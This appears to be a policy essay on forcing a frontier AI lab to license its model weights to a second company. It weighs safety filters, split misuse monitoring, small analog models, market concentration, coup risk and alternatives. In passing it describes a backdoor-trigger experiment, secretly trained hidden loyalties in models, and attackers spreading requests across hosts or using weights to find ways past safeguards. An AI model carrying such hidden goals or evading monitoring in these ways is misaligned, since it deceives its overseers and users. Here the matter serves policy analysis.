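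Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from accreditation rules that favor firms like it, but the question is fair because the labs will hire their own auditors.

The Accord would apply to a licensee only if that company had signed it. Of the big cloud companies that already host other labs' models, Google has signed, but Amazon and Microsoft have not. A's auditor might look at how A supervises the partners it chose, but A would not choose a compulsory licensee and could inspect one only if the licensing order gave it that right.

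The state could make B meet the Accord's standards as a condition of its license. Those standards would still be voluntary for A, so if both companies failed an audit for the same reason, B could lose its license while A would face no legal penalty under the Accord. Congress would be more consistent if it applied one set of standards to every company that runs a frontier model, including hosts that got the weights through an ordinary contract.

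### Looser limits or a common standard

Opponents of licensing can argue that B will win customers by refusing less than A. Filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate work, such as a pharmacist's question about a fatal overdose. A customer who dislikes A's limits could move to B, whereas the Pentagon had to pressure Anthropic when it wanted limits dropped. Evidence from open-weight hosts indirectly supports this worry. Several sold a worse version of Kimi K2 than Moonshot did, and customers who chose by price and speed could easily have missed the difference. A missing safety filter would be even harder to notice, because most customers never trigger one.

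Some loosening would be useful. If A's filter blocks the pharmacist and B has written a better filter for hospitals, patients benefit. The state would need to set a minimum standard for the most dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, and let A and B compete on the rest.

A second host also splits the record of misuse. Suppose A investigates any account that sends ten suspicious requests in a month. If five companies run M with the same rule, an attacker can send nine to each, or 45 in total, without triggering an investigation. A user whom A has banned can also open an account at B. The companies could share the identities of banned users and descriptions of new attacks, but not hospital conversations, which contain patients' private details. To share customer data, rivals would also need an antitrust exemption or clear guidance from the authorities.

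Fixes would spread more slowly too. When A finds a weakness, it can change its own filters immediately. B has to hear about it first, and A may hesitate to describe M's faults to a competitor. An order could require A to warn B within hours and B to install a fix within a day, but if the fix involves retraining, B would need a new set of weights.

Supporters of licensing can answer that it gives the state power over safety that it otherwise lacks. The state could require every licensee to use the same filters and user checks and to report incidents to one office. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the license on Kimi K3's weights restrictive, so developers already attach conditions when they share a model. Tse and colleagues note, however, that such conditions often disappear when others upload modified versions. A state could enforce them much better against a few licensed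 companies with known data centers than a developer can against anyone online. The state would probably benefit most if it also applied the conditions to the original developer.

More companies could also inspect M. Tse and colleagues explain that some safety research needs direct access to a model's weights and internal states, and that outside reviewers can test a developer's claims. B's engineers could look for faults that A had missed or kept quiet about. But B sells M too, so it would have little reason to publicize them, and a confidentiality clause might forbid it. The order would have to let B report faults to a regulator without A's permission. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use a model's weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A dishonest employee at B could look for ways past M's safeguards and use them on A's service.

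### Small models for outside inspection

The analog-model proposal would let many more people do safety research without giving anyone the frontier model. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring each lab to publish a small model trained first on the same data as its frontier model and then on the frontier model's answers. The small model would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters as the large one and come out one to three months after it. Labs that failed to publish could face fines or a temporary ban on new releases.

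They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. A frontier model the size of Kimi K3 would need an analog with between 14 billion and 140 billion parameters, which would cost more. Even $1 million would be only 0.05 percent of the $2 billion that M cost to train in the earlier example.

Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment as evidence that findings about small models hold for larger ones. Researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behavior in models of different sizes. They found an internal adjustment that suppressed the trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than 5 percent of the time. But the largest of these models was only six times the size of the smallest, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times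 the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behavior may appear only in the largest models.

Analogs may be a particularly poor guide to how much harm a model could do without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. A test on M's smaller analog would therefore tend to understate what someone could do with B's copy after removing its refusals. A proper test requires M itself. A state could let vetted auditors run it on A's machines before deciding whether B should have the weights.

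## Whether forced licensing would spread power or move it

A state that chooses which companies receive M, inspects them and can revoke their licenses gains power. Supporters of forced sharing worry more about lab A's power, because they expect a few companies, or even one, to control the best AI. Their arguments support several kinds of forced sharing, though seldom the sharing of weights.

### Why one lab might end up far ahead

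Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several can. Training costs a lot and each extra answer costs little, so a lab's average cost falls as it sells more. In the earlier example, M costs $2 billion to train and $1 per unit to serve. If A alone sells 1 billion units, its average cost is $3 per unit. If a rival trains a similar model and takes half the market, each lab spreads $2 billion over 500 million units, and the average cost rises to $5.

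This is a good economic argument for licensing. If B runs M instead of training its own model, the hospital gets two sellers and society pays for only one training run. But Vipra and Korinek also warn that an error in a model used across an industry could halt the whole industry, and a second host of M would not reduce that risk.

The market has so far been more competitive than this argument suggests. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) counted 14 companies whose models had passed the original GPT-4. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In November 2026 the three leading labs were still within four points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index.

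Korinek and Vipra think such competition may not last. Many digital platforms also started with fierce competition and heavy losses, until one or a few companies survived and began to earn monopoly profits. The rising cost of frontier models reduces the number of labs that a market of a given size can support. The market is growing too, and they consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

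Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in AI research, in which a lab with better internal models can build the next one sooner. If one lab develops a generation of models in nine months while its rivals take twelve, after three years it will have completed four generations and its rivals three, and the gap will keep growing unless progress becomes much harder. Korinek and Vipra propose sharing research results and giving outsiders "swift access" to the leading companies' most intelligent tools.

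A license to run M would do little to break this loop. A's engineers may already be using M's successor by the time A releases M, so the order would have to cover unreleased models, as Microsoft's 2025 research rights at OpenAI did. B's engineers also don't need the weights to use M as a programming tool. A rule that A must sell access to its competitors as promptly as to everyone else would give them most of the benefit without creating another copy of the weights.

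### Treating a model like a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, and a company that controls one layer can favor its own products in the next. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance, like those for railroads, telephones and electricity, because antitrust cases often come after the damage is done.

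Under an equal-access rule, A would have to serve almost anyone at published prices and treat its own hospital software no better than a competitor's. Vipra and Korinek would also require labs to report outages and keep them to a minimum. Some utilities, such as American gas pipelines, need their regulator's approval to abandon a service. A similar rule for M would keep A from suddenly retiring the model or dropping the hospital as a customer.

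These rules limit what A may do with its power but leave M with A alone, so they cannot keep M running if A's servers fail or A goes bankrupt. Price caps would also be difficult to set. Vipra and Korinek point out that a regulator may not know a lab's true costs, that those costs change quickly, and that a cap set too low leads to poor quality or underinvestment. A state that sets the royalty for a compulsory license would have the same problems.

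Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that equal-access rules could let software makers adapt models into new products. A could let companies fine-tune M on A's servers without giving them the model file. A company would get much of what a license to modify M offers, but would lose its version if A cut off its access.

### Sole access and the danger of a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that several independent parties should have access to AI with exceptional skill in hacking, weapons design or strategy, because a small group might seize political power if it alone had such systems. Anyone who wants to seize a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI that could do their work would remove that check.

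For this purpose, the identity of the parties matters more than their number. If A's leaders tried to seize power, a licensee with full use of M could help others resist, unless A had kept a much better model for itself. If the president tried, a company that needed the government's permission to run M would be a weak obstacle. Congress or the courts might be better able to resist if they had their own access to M, and they wouldn't need the right to sell it.

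Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also fear that someone could secretly train a widely used model to serve their own interests. If this happened to M, B's copy would have the same hidden loyalty, and a license would spread it to more customers. B's engineers could search the weights for it, which ordinary customers cannot do, but they might not find it. A model that another lab trained separately would be less likely to have the same loyalty.

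### Who would gain from a license

A licensee needs thousands of chips, so the obvious candidates are the three big cloud companies. Google already has its own frontier models, and Microsoft has trained a model that competes with OpenAI's. An order meant to weaken the developer forced to license its model could strengthen one of these companies.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Four labs with 25 percent each score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Suppose an order moves half of A's sales to a licensee. If the licensee is a newcomer, the score falls to about 2,190. If it is one of the other three labs, its share rises to 37.5 percent and the score to about 2,810. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800,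 so they would presume that a merger that raised the score this much was harmful. The score doesn't count the benefit to M's users of having two sellers instead of one.

The license would also give B little control over the technology. Even if the order covered M's successors, B would depend on A for every new model, and A would decide what each model learns, which languages it handles well and which requests it refuses.

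The state could gain much more. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how officials can gain leverage even under a voluntary scheme. Under the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, which makes taking part a competitive advantage. A classified benchmark determines which models the framework covers, so a lab has to deal with the government to find out whether its model is covered. The framework could still become irrelevant if companies saw no reason to join. A compulsory license would give officials more leverage, because a host that lost its license would have no product left, whereas Anthropic still had its models when the Pentagon turned against it.

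The state could limit this leverage by licensing every company that meets published conditions, as the Chemical Foundation did with the German patents, and letting courts review refusals. But each additional company that holds the weights raises the risk of theft, so officials will always have a plausible security reason to reject an applicant. A rule that protects M from theft therefore tends to give officials more discretion over who may sell it.

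Licensing could also discourage A's rivals, even though it takes nothing from them directly. Korinek and Vipra explain that the hope of monopoly profits attracted many of the companies that entered digital platform markets. Suppose a newcomer could spend $2 billion on a model that has a 60 percent chance of leading the market and earning $4 billion, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected earnings are $2.4 billion, so it goes ahead. If the state requires the leading model to be licensed, and this cuts the leader's earnings to $3 billion, the newcomer's expected earnings fall to $1.8 billion and it stays out. A royalty that fully made up the loss would avoid this, but would also take away most of the price cut for buyers.

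The state could wait to force licensing until one lab had led for, say, two years. This should discourage few newcomers, since few count on such a long lead. In Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, however, the optimal policy gives the most protection to the firm that is furthest ahead. The model covers growth and welfare but leaves out coups and captured governments. People who fear a dominant lab mainly for political reasons could accept slower progress to prevent one.

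### One national project or several

Security and pluralism can require different policies, as the choice between one national AI project and several shows. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task a person can.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the US government's best security. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew much larger than the separate projects combined, it might have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought expects theft to become harder but thieves to try harder, and cannot tell which effect would be larger. It is also unsure whether a merger would reduce racing. A merger would end the race between Western companies, though regulation could slow that race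 too, and companies sometimes compete to be safer. A larger American lead might let the United States slow down at a critical moment, but China might respond to the merger by speeding up.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. A single project would also probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of several projects would, because there is only one president. Given this risk of concentrated power, Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, but it stresses that it is very unsure.

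Forethought also considers letting many companies fine-tune a single project's models and compete to sell access to them, which would be a licensing scheme with only one developer. This would help customers, but Forethought considers it a weaker check on power than real rivals because the arrangement would depend on "policy, not competitive survival". A government could withdraw the licenses more easily than it could get rid of several independent labs.

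An order to license M in a market dominated by A would have a similar weakness. A would still make every decision about training, and the risk of theft would be higher because several companies would hold the weights. Teaching B to build successors would create a real second developer, but it would also add a competitor to the race and another team that could build a dangerous system by mistake.

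Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues for an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI. This would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Countries outside the project would also benefit, which would give them less reason to steal the weights or start a rival project. The project would check power only if the participating governments could stop its strongest member. A French hospital might gain more from such a project than from a license that moved M from one American company to another, because that license would leave it as dependent on Washington as before.

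### Proposals close to a weights license

No bill, agency paper or law review article appears to propose making a frontier lab license its weights to another company. Economists come closest with the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must give competitors in a neighboring market access to something they cannot do without. Vipra and Korinek think it could suit labs that turn their models into platforms. The doctrine would be an uncertain basis for an order in the United States, since the Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognized it. It would also fit an order to open M's interface to software makers better than an order to give B the weights.

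The *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, may be about letting AI agents use large platforms, since the initials after "Artificial Intelligence" spell AGENT. Its title sounds closer to forced licensing because it mentions access and "nondiscriminatory transfer," but it does not mention model weights.

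Other bills would give the government, but not competitors, access to models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that would require developers to hand over weights, code and training data on request for evaluation. Refusing would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Senator Mark Warner's milder Secure AI Act would require labs to give the government access for testing, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, but labs would not need approval to release a model or have to fix problems the tests found. The June executive order only invites companies to submit models, up to 30 days before release.

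A law like the 2025 proposal would solve one practical problem for a later licensing order, because the government could already obtain the file. But testers need a copy only briefly and under strict limits, while B would need one every day. Congress has also been considering rules that treat the spread of weights as a danger. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, lists unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside loss of control of the model.

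Compulsory licenses on training content would probably help new developers more than any of these. García argues in ProMarket that without them, a few dominant companies could surround themselves with "data moats". Access to the same books and news archives as those companies would help a newcomer train its own model, whereas a license to M would help it sell A's model. The newcomer would still need chips and engineers.

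### What the labs want, and what they may agree among themselves

No leading lab is known to have asked the government to make it license its weights to competitors. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported a different kind of licensing, in which companies need government permission to operate. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that such permits enrich the companies that already have them, but it would keep two other parts of Altman and Smith's idea, common standards and a new federal agency. Permits make it harder for others to enter the market, so a state that required them would have a better case for making permit holders share their weights.

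Companies that share models willingly also protect their own interests. Meta made its Llama models downloadable, but the license excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising, and that its first model was too far behind the frontier to matter unless it was open. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. That would reduce the number of developers, whereas a second source is meant to add a supplier.

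Some people in the industry deny that labs have lasting power. In a memo leaked in 2023, a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any great advantage over open-source developers. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, because the most advanced models still need computing power, data and talent that few companies have. If the engineer was right, an order to share M would soon be pointless, since competitors would catch up anyway.

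Labs could arrange a backup without a government order by agreeing to serve each other's customers in an emergency. American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A narrow agreement about outages would probably be legal because it keeps customers supplied, but labs could easily learn each other's prices and spare capacity while planning it.

Congress is considering an antitrust exemption for a different kind of cooperation. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's summary, companies could share information about defined AI security risks and coordinate limited delays or restrictions. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the risks.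 The exemption would help labs jointly hold back a model, but it does not seem to cover an agreement to keep the hospital supplied, so labs would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law or a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act for that.

### Other ways to spread power

The table compares a license with five alternatives, assuming that each works roughly as intended.

| Policy | What the hospital has if A fails | Developers of frontier models | New holders of M's weights | Who gains leverage |
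|---|---|---|---|---|
| License B to run M | The same model | No more than before, perhaps fewer | Every licensee | Officials who choose licensees |
| Buy from several developers | Another lab's model, if tested | Helps to keep rivals in business | None | Large buyers |
| Build a public model | The public model | One more, if it keeps up | None | The government, as a supplier |
| Fund open-weight models | An open model, perhaps months behind | More, if several get money | None | Officials who award the money |
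| Separate clouds from labs | Another lab's model | Perhaps fewer, if labs lose investors | None | Regulators |
| Nationalize the leading labs | Whatever the state provides | One | None, and perhaps fewer | The president |

Buying from several developers supports independent labs without creating any copies, so it serves both security and pluralism. But it depends on those labs staying close in capability. If Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop let A pull far ahead, the government would have nobody else to buy from, and a license would look more attractive. Purchasing rules can therefore help prevent a monopoly but can't do much about one that already exists.

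A public option is a government service that competes with private ones at a set price. Narechania and Sitaraman, who mainly have cloud computing in mind, expect it to keep private prices down and expect private competition to keep the public service good. The National Science Foundation has proposed a shared research service that would offer computing power and data, but Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the service might buy its capacity from the big cloud companies and so strengthen them.

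A public frontier model would cost far more, because the state would have to pay for a new training run every time the frontier advanced. The state could instead run open-weight models on public computers, which would be cheaper and good enough for most letters and routine checks. This would give the hospital a backup that A does not control, but the state could still switch it off.

If the state paid developers to publish their weights, it would not have to approve each host. Korinek and Vipra see a clear economic benefit in open release, since one person's use of a model's weights doesn't reduce what others can use. But they warn that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments will have to give up some competition for safety, and open release might then no longer be possible. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models weaken the largest companies. Hosts still need chips and cloud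 services, and a cloud company can turn free software into its own paid product, as they say Amazon did with a database service based on the open-source MongoDB.

Structural separation would bar cloud companies from also owning labs. The Hepburn Act of 1906 similarly barred railroads from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in. Narechania and Sitaraman favor such rules because a regulator only has to check what a company owns, while an equal-treatment rule requires constant monitoring. Separation would make clouds safer licensees, because they would no longer have models of their own to favor, but it would not give the hospital a second source of M.

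Separating clouds from labs could also deprive labs of their main investors. Microsoft had put about $11 billion into OpenAI by 2024, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Without that money, there might be fewer independent developers, though the rule is meant to create more. Vipra and Korinek would break up AI companies only if other measures failed to keep the market open to competitors. If the state did separate clouds from labs, it could phase the change in so that labs had time to find other funding.

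Nationalization would transfer A's private power to the government. Forethought's doubts about a single project apply fully to nationalization. The June export controls showed that Washington can already stop a private lab from selling a model. If the government owned all the frontier labs, the hospital could no longer switch to a rival's frontier model when officials withdrew M.
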